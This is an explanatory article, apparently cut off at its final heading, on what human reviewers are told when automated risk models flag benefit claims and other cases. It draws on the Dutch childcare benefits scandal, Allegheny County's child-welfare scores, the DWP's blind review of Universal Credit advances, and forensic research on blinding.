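# Telling Human Reviewers Why an Automated System Flagged a Case

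## What happens when an automated system passes a case to a person?

Benefit agencies, banks and social media platforms run automated checks on far more claims, payments and posts than their staff could read. Most cases go through without anyone looking at them. The system flags some of the rest, marking them as suspect or too uncertain for it to decide, and passes them to a person. This handover is called an escalation, and the person who then decides the case is the reviewer, such as a caseworker, fraud analyst or content moderator. Organisations differ widely in what they tell reviewers about why a case was flagged. Some show a score, some show a written explanation, and some deliberately show nothing.

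### From score to decision

In an invented example, Dana Price works part-time in a bakery, declares wages of £900 a month and applies for help with her rent. The agency has her form, her payment history and a feed of her bank transactions. A model that the agency trained on past claims uses these to estimate the chance, from 0 to 1, that her claim breaks a rule. Dana's number is 0.31. Real systems produce similar output. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent.

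The system then applies a threshold. Suppose the agency has set it at 0.20. Dana's claim is above the threshold, so the system's verdict, its own answer on the case, is "high risk".

The threshold for flagging a case can be much lower than an outsider would guess. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) used a threshold of 0.051 in *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset of bank account applications for testing how people and models share fraud work. They chose that value so that the model would flag 5% of the legitimate applications, and it caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. An application just above the threshold goes to an analyst as an alert, even though it is about eighteen times as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent if the score is a sound probability.

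Staffing also helps to set the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives limited human capacity as the reason organisations screen cases with an alert model. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, tunes its alert threshold to keep five analysts busy, then staffs the team with six. The simulated analysts take alerts in order of arrival, at a median of six minutes each, and an alert that nobody resolves in time expires. The six minutes is an assumption, but real thresholds do depend on headcount. An agency that hires more reviewers can lower its threshold and flag a claim that it would have paid without review a month earlier, even though nothing about the claimant has changed.

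Finally, the reviewer opens the file. Dana's bank statement shows £900 from the bakery and £550 from someone called E. Price. The statement is evidence, which means material the reviewer can check directly, not the system's account of it. The reviewer can pay, refuse or ask Dana about the £550. Paying would be an override, which means a decision against the system's verdict.

### Suspicion and deferral

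Dana's claim reached a person because its score was high. In another kind of escalation, called a deferral, a case goes to a person because the model's answer is too unreliable to act on.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a deferral system for deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain animals. Their model gives each photo *x* a score *m(x)* between 0 and 1. If the score falls between two thresholds (θ₁ ≤ *m(x)* ≤ θ₂), a person decides; otherwise the model's answer stands. The team searched a grid of threshold pairs for the one that gave people and model the highest combined accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of photos that people review. They chose to defer 1% of photos. Deferral is meant to catch mistakes by the model that a person would not make. On past data, the model alone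 was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%, while a perfect choice between the two for each photo would have reached 99.4%.

Simpler systems use only the model's uncertainty to decide whether to pass a case to a person. Alves and colleagues describe this approach, called rejection learning, and contrast it with learning to defer, which also takes into account how well the person is likely to do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also accounts for the queue, because the downside of handing over one more case depends on how many are already waiting.

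A reviewer ought to read the two kinds of escalation differently. Suspicion counts against the claimant, though perhaps only a little. Deferral is mostly information about the model, and if the screen also shows which way the model was leaning, that leaning deserves little weight, because the system deferred exactly where its answers are poor. (It is not quite neutral. Where only 1% of claims break a rule, a claim with a well-founded score of 0.5 is still fifty times as likely as the average claim to be a violation.)

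The same facts can produce either kind of referral. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case much like Dana's in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In its example, a welfare system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income, because the case doesn't fit the system's criteria. One agency's model might treat the £550 as a sign of fraud, while another's might stop because the form and the bank feed disagree. The reviewer would see the same file either way and, without a note of which had happened, could easily mistake a request for help for an accusation. A model may also be uncertain about a case it doesn't defer. The EDPS warns that many systems have no explicit mechanism for handing over hard cases, even when they detect high uncertainty.

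### What the screen can show

The table runs from the least a reviewer might see to the most, using Dana's claim throughout.

| What the reviewer sees | Dana's claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The claim sits in the ordinary work queue with no mark on it |
| The source of the referral | "Referred by automated risk check" |
| A score | "Risk 0.31 (threshold 0.20)" |
| A rule label | "Possible undeclared income" |
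| The main factors | "Starting value 0.04; deposits above declared wages +0.19; new address +0.05; first claim +0.03" |
| A written rationale | "The claimant declared £900 for March but received £1,450. The difference suggests a second job." |
| The evidence itself | The claim form, the March payslip, and the bank statement with £550 from E. Price |

Here, a reason is whatever the organisation offers as the ground for the flag, so the rule label, the factors and the rationale all count. The factors are a feature attribution, which splits the score into the contribution of each input. A language model usually writes the rationale. In the table's example, the rationale's sums are correct, but its conclusion is wrong because the £550 is a loan repayment from Dana's sister.

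The earlier rows differ in how much the reviewer learns about the system, while the last row concerns the claim. An agency can hand over the whole file without a reason, or a fluent reason with almost no file. Much of the disagreement about what reviewers should see is about whether good evidence makes the reason unnecessary. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) favors showing more. It calls for confidence scores alongside the system's outputs, and for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision under review.

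### What the reviewer is for

How much a reviewer needs to know depends on the reviewer's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what they want that person to do. They identify nine possible roles, some of them unflattering, such as slowing the process down or taking the blame.

A human reviewer's most obvious job is to correct flags on cases that break no rule. The MIDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began garnishing wages and tax refunds when no reply came. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found an error rate of 93%, while in cases a human had reviewed, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. That is still far too high, and the two groups of cases may have differed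 in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the reviewers helped.

Reviewers also bring in context that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk model that assumes blood transfusions are available, used on a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. In Dana's case, the missing context is a loan between sisters. A reviewer who knows which facts the model had can more easily see what is missing and supply it.

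Some faults show up only across many cases. Suppose a hundred "undeclared income" flags turn out to be caused by relatives repaying each other. Overriding each flag helps that claimant, but the rule will keep flagging similar repayments. The EDPS checklist therefore asks organisations to record and analyse every override, and to give operators the authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem. Reviewers will find it harder to notice the pattern if they never see the rule label.

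The reviewer's last job is to answer for the decision. If Dana's payment stops, she can ask an official why, and argue. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold the reviewer responsible when that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to decide. A reviewer who lacks these may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. The EDPS also includes information in its four conditions for effective oversight, along with the means to intervene, the freedom to use them, and intentions that suit the role.

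### What a flag is worth

Suppose Dana's agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1%) break a rule. The system catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other claims.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 claims that reach a reviewer, 900 are violations. The system's precision, the share of flagged cases that really are violations, is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%. More than five in six flags are wrong because honest claims are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the dishonest ones. At six minutes a claim, reviewers spend 585 hours on the queue, including 495 hours on honest claims.

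A system's precision depends on how common violations are. If 10% of claims broke a rule, the same system would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, a precision of 67%. At 0.1%, precision would fall below 2%, but reviewers in all three offices would see the same "high risk" label.

This matters as soon as the reviewer finds something. Suppose an unexplained deposit turns up in 60% of claims that break a rule and 20% of claims that don't, so finding one triples the odds of a violation. A reviewer who knows the precision starts from odds of 900 to 4,950, triples them, and arrives at a 35% chance that the claim is bad, which is a reason to phone Dana. Another reviewer has heard that the system "catches 90%" and thinks this means 90% of flags are right. That reviewer starts from odds of 9 to 1 and arrives at 96%, which looks like a reason to refuse the claim.

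Tripling the odds is justified only if the system's score didn't already take the deposit into account. If the deposit is what pushed the score over the threshold, the reviewer has counted it twice, and the true figure drops back towards 15%. To weigh a flag properly, the reviewer therefore needs some idea of what it was based on as well as the system's precision.

Precision has been measured for some real systems, and it can change between a pilot and full rollout. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, matched Child Benefit claims against travel records to find claimants who seemed to have left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC confirmed the claimant was ineligible in 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot and 38% in the first full rollout, when it opened 23,794 enquiries. Many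 of the unconfirmed matches were wrong, though not all were proven so. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* puts the number of eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended without warning at over 8,000. Between the pilot and the rollout, HMRC dropped a check on whether the claimant was in work, according to a parliamentary finding that the Public Accounts Committee cites, and this may explain part of the fall.

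The DWP gives each housing benefit recipient a risk score and flags some of them for review, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. In the pilot, two-thirds of high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of live use, however, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, The Guardian reported from official figures that Big Brother Watch had obtained. A reviewer who was told only the pilot figure in training would have expected about two-thirds of flagged claims to be wrong, when only about a third were.

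Even a current precision figure can mislead, because agencies often measure precision by what their reviewers decide. In DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials count a referral as correct if the human decision maker went on to deny payment. Where reviewers tend to go along with flags, such a measure would improve without the model getting any better. The department's headline claim is that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, but this doesn't show how many flags are correct unless the base rate is known. Three times a base rate of 1% is 3%, while three times 20% is 60%.

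Dutch officials who reviewed flagged childcare benefit claims got no information about why the system had scored a family as high risk. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) condemned this as a failure of accountability. British officials who review flagged requests for Universal Credit advances are not given a risk rating or told that a model sent them the case, and the Department for Work and Pensions lists this among its safeguards against bias.

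## What goes wrong when reviewers are not told why a case was flagged?

Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch officials reviewed tens of thousands of flagged benefit claims without being told why the system had flagged them. The government has since recognised thousands of those claimants as victims of a wider scandal over childcare benefits, which forced the cabinet to resign in January 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the lack of reasons, because the same families also faced very strict rules and an agency under pressure to recover money.

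### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for families on low incomes. The state pays in advance, so parents who receive too much must later repay the excess. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority, which ran the scheme, policed it more and more harshly from 2011 because the government feared fraud.

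In April 2013 the authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, began running a risk classification model before each monthly payment. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later investigated and published its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020. Staff had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application or change on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and combined these into a risk score from 0 to 1. Another indicator was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received a higher risk score.

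Most applications scored close to 0, with an average of 0.05 and more than 90% below 0.2, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. The ministry explained in a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that applications in which nothing had changed did not go to a reviewer. The office picked the highest-scoring applications from the rest, up to the number its reviewers could handle that month. The data protection authority gives that number as 100, but the office's later count of 26,054 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019 works out at about 360 a month.

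The reviewers did not know the score, and the tax authority told investigators that the reviewer "does not know why the system selects a case". The junior finance minister Aukje de Vries (2022) told parliament in *Beantwoording van Kamervragen Azarkan (DENK) over het Risicoclassificatiemodel van Toeslagen* that cases arrived with only a citizen service number attached. Reviewers could look up other details in the case system, though, and the data protection authority found that they looked at nationality there.

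Amnesty says selected families had their benefits suspended. But according to the ministry, new claimants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. Families already on the benefit kept receiving the old amount, it says, but had to wait for any increase they had asked for.

The office published its count of the outcomes in 2024 in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Reviewers stopped the childcare benefit in 39% of cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. The average claim was worth €9,971 before review, and review reduced it by an average of €4,488.

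Amnesty reports that families caught up in the wider scandal went on to face problems including debt, eviction, illness and divorce. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The data protection authority ruled that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory, and the finance minister was fined €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data, Computable reported.

### Checking the file instead of the flag

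Reviewers who aren't told why a case was flagged can't check whether the flag is right, so they can only look for anything wrong in the file. A file that has to meet many requirements often has something wrong with it. Suppose Dana's claim is flagged over the £550 deposit, and her landlord also forgot to sign the tenancy agreement. A reviewer who knows the reason for the flag will see that the signature has nothing to do with it, but one who doesn't may refuse the claim over the missing signature, and the agency's records will count the flag as correct.

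The Dutch reviewers worked this way, testing each application against legal requirements that the office interpreted strictly until the end of 2019. A reviewer could stop the benefit and demand money back because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, according to a second letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). Amnesty reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, although it has no obvious connection with the distance to the nursery or the applicant's citizenship.

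The 63% of reviews that ended in a cut or a stop is the share of files in which a strict reviewer found some ground for paying less, so it should not be read as the model's precision. If 40% of all applications had a paperwork fault of this kind, a model that picked applications at random would appear to be right 40% of the time. The office had staff review some randomly chosen applications, which could be used to measure that baseline, but the 2024 count covers only those the model selected.

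According to the Ministerie van Financiën, staff also used reviewed cases as examples when they updated the model. If a reviewer stopped a single mother's benefit over a signature, her application could become an example of an incorrect one, and later applications like hers would tend to score higher.

The office could reply that reviewers were right to check the whole file. The model estimated the risk of any error, not of a particular one, and reviewers who checked only the reasons for a flag might miss errors elsewhere. Most selections also had no single reason to pass on. The Ministerie van Financiën found that a selected claimant who had scored differently on one indicator would probably still have been in the highest risk group.

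"Single parent, low income, long way to the nursery" doesn't give a reviewer anything to check. But it would still have been useful, because the reviewer would have known that the application only resembled others that had contained errors, and that nobody had found a discrepancy in it.

### What reviewers assume

When reviewers are not told why a case was flagged, they may guess the reason. The Dutch reviewers belonged to teams for "intensive" supervision, so they could reasonably guess that a case was in their queue because it looked suspicious. It is difficult to establish whether this made them harsher.

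The closest thing to a test is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own files. Staff who had never handled the model's cases went through 2,400 files and recorded what the original reviewers had done. The model had selected half of the files, and the rest had reached reviewers by other routes. Two outside professors checked the design and results. For childcare, the comparison group was large claims, which the office considered risky because of their size. The housing benefit comparison proved unsuitable, so only the childcare figures are of much use.

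On several measures, reviewers treated the model's cases more gently. They tried to phone someone about 96 of the model's 600 claims, compared with 77 of 600 in the comparison group. When a claimant had not replied or had sent only some of the documents, reviewers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 of the model's cases, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

One difference, however, suggests that reviewers did not presume everyone in the queue was guilty. Reviewers could mark a claimant for special treatment, which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did this for 233 of the 600 claims the model selected and 186 of the others. Among claims they had stopped, they marked 91 of the model's 100 and 51 of the other 100. But where they had left the benefit unchanged or raised it, they marked only 10 of the model's 200 claims, compared with 47 of the other 200. Reviewers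 who presumed guilt would probably have marked more of the people they cleared.

The study is seriously limited, however, because it can't show whether missing reasons led to more stops. Its designers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised claims from each group, so it can only compare how reviewers treated people whose claims ended the same way. It also doesn't record whether reviewers in the comparison group knew why they had received a case. It remains plausible that reviewers become more suspicious when they aren't given a reason, but the Dutch files give this idea little support.

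### Faults that many cases share

The citizenship indicator remained in the childcare model for over five years. A reviewer might have noticed that many of the files came from single parents on low incomes or from people without Dutch nationality. But people on low incomes also receive the largest benefits, so the reviewer could not tell whether the model was singling these groups out or whether they made up much of the caseload anyway. A reviewer who could see the indicators would have known immediately.

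Staff elsewhere have asked for this kind of knowledge. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) cites research in which child welfare workers who used algorithms daily stressed the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Looking back in 2021, the Dutch ministry also wanted better feedback between its data specialists and its reviewers.

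Yet people who did know about the indicators failed to act. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of citizenship in 2013, the year the model started, and the office kept it. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, showed how long someone had been in the country, so it was partly a proxy for nationality. The ministry gave parliament a document describing this indicator in November 2021 but did not point out the link with nationality until the following April. If reviewers had been told about the indicators, more people could have noticed the problem, but this would have helped only if someone with the power to change the model had listened to them.

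### What the claimant can answer

A reviewer who doesn't know why a case was flagged can't tell the person affected. Dana could answer "Who is E. Price?" in one sentence, but a letter asking for three months of bank statements gives her no reason to mention her sister.

According to Amnesty International, Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or what evidence was missing, often got no answer. However, the office's files in the 2024 study show that reviewers had written to 448 of the 600 childcare claimants whom the model selected, and 441 of those letters clearly stated what information the office needed. The accounts may differ partly because they draw on different cases, since Amnesty relies partly on a 2017 investigation by the national ombudsman into the treatment of 232 families. Both accounts can also be true, because a letter can list the documents to send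 without explaining what the office doubts. A parent who has sent everything on the list can still lose the benefit without learning why.

About half of the 448 claimants sent nothing or only some of what the reviewer had asked for. Of the 600 claimants, 67 who lost money objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so the rest would probably have succeeded less often. Still, some people who had a good answer probably didn't give it.

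This is only partly because the reviewers did not know why a case was flagged. A reviewer who stops a benefit over a missing signature knows about the signature and can tell the parent.

### Strict rules and recovery targets

If the office had shown its reviewers every indicator but changed nothing else, a missing signature would still have cost a family the whole benefit. According to Amnesty, the tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it added the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without any check, and they could no longer repay in instalments. The office had written this presumption of guilt into its rules, so it didn't depend on what any reviewer assumed.

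Reminders are another example. The law required the office to send one before it stopped a benefit because of a missing or incomplete reply. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where reviewers stopped childcare benefit, they had asked for information but sent no reminder. In some cases the office lost documents that parents had sent, and telling reviewers why the model chose those families would not have recovered them.

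Suppose instead that the office had relaxed its rules but still not told reviewers why cases were flagged. A reviewer who found an unsigned contract would have asked for a signature and then paid. The model would still have harmed foreigners and poor families by singling them out for delays and paperwork, but far fewer of them would have faced ruinous debts.

The rules also seem to have mattered more, judging by the number of recognised victims. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare claims the model selected, the government had recognised 4,451 as victims by January 2024, only a fraction of the number who had come forward by 2021. In the office's sample, excluding files chosen because the claimants were recognised victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. For claims that ended the same way, being selected by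 the model made almost no difference to a family's chance of being recognised as a victim.

The missing reasons account for a smaller but still serious part of the harm. Reviewers could not notice that a flag was baseless or that thousands of flags relied on the same discriminatory indicator, and they could not tell a family why it had been flagged. Knowing the reasons might have helped them limit the damage done by a bad model and bad rules.

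### A score without its context

Some Dutch officials did receive the score. In 2022 the Ministry of Finance disclosed that a screening team had been adding the score to its assessments of suspected abuse. The team could pass this information on to fraud teams, and even to the intensive supervision teams that reviewed applications by hand. The score estimated the chance that an application contained an error, but someone looking for fraud could easily read it as the chance that the family was cheating. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the office had confused the two.

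If 60 of every 100 high-scoring applications contain an error and 3 of those errors are deliberate, an investigator who takes a score of 0.85 to mean an 85% chance of fraud overestimates that chance by a factor of almost thirty. An investigator who has no score, and starts from how rare fraud is among claimants in general, will be much closer to the truth.

The score could also be out of date. De Vries told parliament that, as far as the ministry knew in 2022, officials had kept using results from the model's last run, in late 2019, until July 2020. It is unclear how much harm any of this did. According to the office's 2024 study, the accounting firm PwC looked at the use of the scores in joint projects with other agencies and found that it had not directly led to cuts or stops.

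A reason can mislead in a similar way. If a reviewer's screen had shown only "not a Dutch citizen", the reviewer would have learned that citizenship counted against the applicant, but not that this indicator could never trigger a selection by itself or that it was becoming less useful every year. A prejudiced reviewer might have taken the reason as confirmation of their prejudice.

### How hotline staff worked around wrong scores

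In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, without reasons. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the county produces the score. One model predicts the chance that a child will be removed from home, and another predicts the chance of a further call about the child. The county ranks each prediction on a 20-point scale, so 20 means the riskiest 5%, whatever the actual probability. The screen shows the highest score that any child in the family received from either model. A worker who sees a 20 can't tell from the number which child it refers to, which outcome it predicts or how likely that outcome is.

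If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the models wrong inputs, often zeros instead of real values. Many scores were only slightly off, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the scores the screen should have shown and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

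Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices moved closer to its scores. They still used their own judgment: among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits to the families supported that judgment. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

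Staff corrected less for scores that were too high, the error closer to a wrong flag in a benefits queue. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and still investigated 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated numbers.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did so well mainly because they had other information. They had the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct even when the model had received a zero. They also had time to look and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. It is unclear whether newer staff, who have never worked without a score, would do the same.

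The staff could have produced these results without spotting a fault. In the data, a worker who sends someone out after reading about three earlier investigations looks the same as one who has corrected a score that was too low. The study therefore shows that good evidence can keep a bad score from leading to a bad decision, but not that people can tell when an unexplained score is wrong. It also had no comparison group that received reasons. "Wrong" here means wrongly calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be inaccurate for a particular child.

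*Better Together* (2025), a more recent field experiment in child protection, compared workers who had an algorithm with workers who did not. Those with the algorithm shifted their investigations towards children who were at higher risk in ways the score did not capture. The paper notes that what the caller reports often matters more to the decision than the family's history.

A hotline worker weighs the score against a fresh account from someone who knows the child, and can decide that nothing needs to happen. The Dutch reviewers also had a file to read, but they were checking an application against a list of legal requirements they had been told to apply strictly, so reading the file more carefully could turn up more grounds for stopping the benefit.

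De-Arteaga and her colleagues thought that giving the hotline staff reasons could have helped or hurt. If the screen had listed the inputs behind each score, someone might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault much sooner. But staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records that had kept them from being misled.

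## Why do some agencies hide the reason from reviewers on purpose?

Reviewers at Britain's DWP know as little about a flag as the Dutch reviewers did, but DWP considers this a safeguard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects to find. It also mixes requests that its model did not flag into the queue as control cases, which makes it harder for staff to assume that every case is suspicious.

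### The Universal Credit advances model

People who have just claimed Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first regular payment, and repay it later. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Its staff used to check every claimant's circumstances at an appointment first. After DWP opened online applications, it received around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. DWP's top official, Peter Schofield, repeated that estimate to MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025).

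DWP has used the model since 2021, as one of several controls it added in response. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests. The model scores new requests in real time, and those it scores as high risk go to an employee, who reviews the available information and decides whether to pay. The referral leaves out the score and the model's role, and DWP says it also sends reviewers a mix of flagged and control cases "to mitigate against human bias".

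A refusal does less damage here than it did in the Netherlands because the claimant can ask for another advance and DWP decides the Universal Credit claim separately. When a reviewer approves a flagged request, the money arrives a median of one day later than it would have without any fraud check. That median excludes honest people whom the reviewer wrongly refused and doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

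The model's direct savings are small. According to Schofield, reviewers refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

### The 2024–25 results

DWP found that reviewers refused flagged requests at 2.9 times the rate for a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This can't mean half of each, because the sample's refusal rate would then be at least half the rate for flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2. With a ratio of 2.9, flagged requests can make up at most 34% of the sample. DWP probably sampled both groups at the same rate, or weighted the results.

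DWP does not publish how many control cases its reviewers see in an ordinary week, and that number matters more to the safeguard than the design of the sample. If 19 of every 20 requests in the queue are flagged, a reviewer can safely assume that any given request was flagged.

The same assessment compares age groups. In the table, 1 means the same likelihood as for claimants aged 35 to 44.

| Age | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that the reviewer refuses a flagged request |
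|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |

The oldest group made only 0.1% of the requests, so its figures are unreliable. But the model also flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as the comparison group, and reviewers refused far fewer of those flagged requests. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected and promised to retrain it. DWP had not published details of the retraining by April 2026, when Trendall (2026) looked into the system in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

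The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. DWP says in paragraph 21 of the assessment that reviewers were equally likely to refuse flagged requests from the two groups, but in paragraph 25 it refers to a "reduced likelihood" that flags on non-UK nationals were correct. The figures support paragraph 21, because the relative likelihood of refusal was 0.97 and the difference from 1 was not statistically significant.

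The burden on the two groups can be unequal even when refusal rates are equal. If flags are equally accurate for both, an honest non-UK national is still more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to face a review. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined the model and closed its inquiry without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says confidential information from DWP satisfied the IMA that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The disparity could still arise because ordinary claim details can differ between the groups.

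### Reviews of existing claims

DWP has hidden scores from reviewers elsewhere too. The campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People spent three years investigating a system that gives people on benefits a risk score. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers don't see the score and receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove had hoped to challenge the system in court, but ended the case after concluding that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review.

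Foxglove's conclusion is reasonable for what happens after a review begins. But the score presumably affects who gets reviewed, since DWP would otherwise have little reason to calculate it. People the system rarely selects are less likely to lose money, even if every reviewer is fair.

The distinction between selecting and deciding also affects what DWP tells the public. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023 and what proportion had been upheld. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests for review before payment, but it gave the MP no figures. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing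 a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

### An independent second look

The main argument for blind review is that a second check catches more errors when it does not depend on the first. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and an independent reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of those. Then 0.5% of honest claimants lose their money. If the reviewer copies the system instead, the agency pays for a second check that adds nothing, and 5% of honest claimants lose their money.

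Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether to hide earlier conclusions from reviewers. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) call it "worse than ineffective" to have a second firearms examiner confirm a match while knowing the first examiner's conclusion, because the result looks like independent agreement. They cite the only empirical study of such checks, which used real European casework and found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. For example, if 2% of non-blind checks ended in disagreement, about 9% of blind checks would. The study shows that knowing the first conclusion suppresses disagreement, but it could not tell which examiner was right, so it does not show that blind checks are more accurate.

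Expectations can mislead examiners even without a colleague's opinion. In a 2023 proficiency test, examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, and none of the four matched. They wrongly reported a match 19% of the time, excluding one very easy comparison. Some had assumed there had to be a match somewhere. Benefits reviewers could make the same assumption about a queue with no control cases. Scurich and Albright also describe a US ballistics database that sends examiners possible matches with the instruction that a trained examiner "must" confirm the lead. A benefits screen that displays "high risk, please verify" is similar.

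Blinding doesn't make two reviewers' mistakes unrelated, however. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when one examiner had wrongly ruled out a match, an independent second examiner would repeat the mistake 19% of the time. Examiners in the study made this error in 8.8% of the comparisons where the prints did match, so a repeat was about twice as likely as it would be if the errors were unrelated. In Dana's case, a model and a hurried reviewer could both misclassify the £550 from E. Price as wages, even if the reviewer hadn't seen the model's output.

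### Hiding information or delaying it

Forensic science offers less support for DWP's approach to reasons. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the psychologist Itiel Dror separates information that is irrelevant to the task from information that examiners need but that can still bias them. A suspect's criminal record is the first kind, since it can't show whether two fingerprints match. Fingerprint examiners see it in over 40% of requests, and Dror would hide it from them.

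The suspect's fingerprint can't be withheld, because the examiner needs it for the comparison. But an examiner who studies it first may start to see its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. Dror's answer is linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners see information. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner studies the mark alone and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure then limits how the examiner can change that first analysis and requires a record of any changes. An expanded version covers other kinds of information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

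Dror stresses that the method is more about putting information in the best order than about withholding it, whereas DWP never tells the reviewer why a case was flagged. The forensic work supports hiding a verdict such as "high risk" while the reviewer is forming a view, because it is another examiner's conclusion. A reason such as "deposits above declared wages" is harder to classify, because it directs the reviewer to the relevant lines of the bank statement but also suggests what they ought to find there. A benefits reviewer with three months of transactions might need that direction, while a fingerprint examiner comparing two images hardly does.

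### Cleaner records

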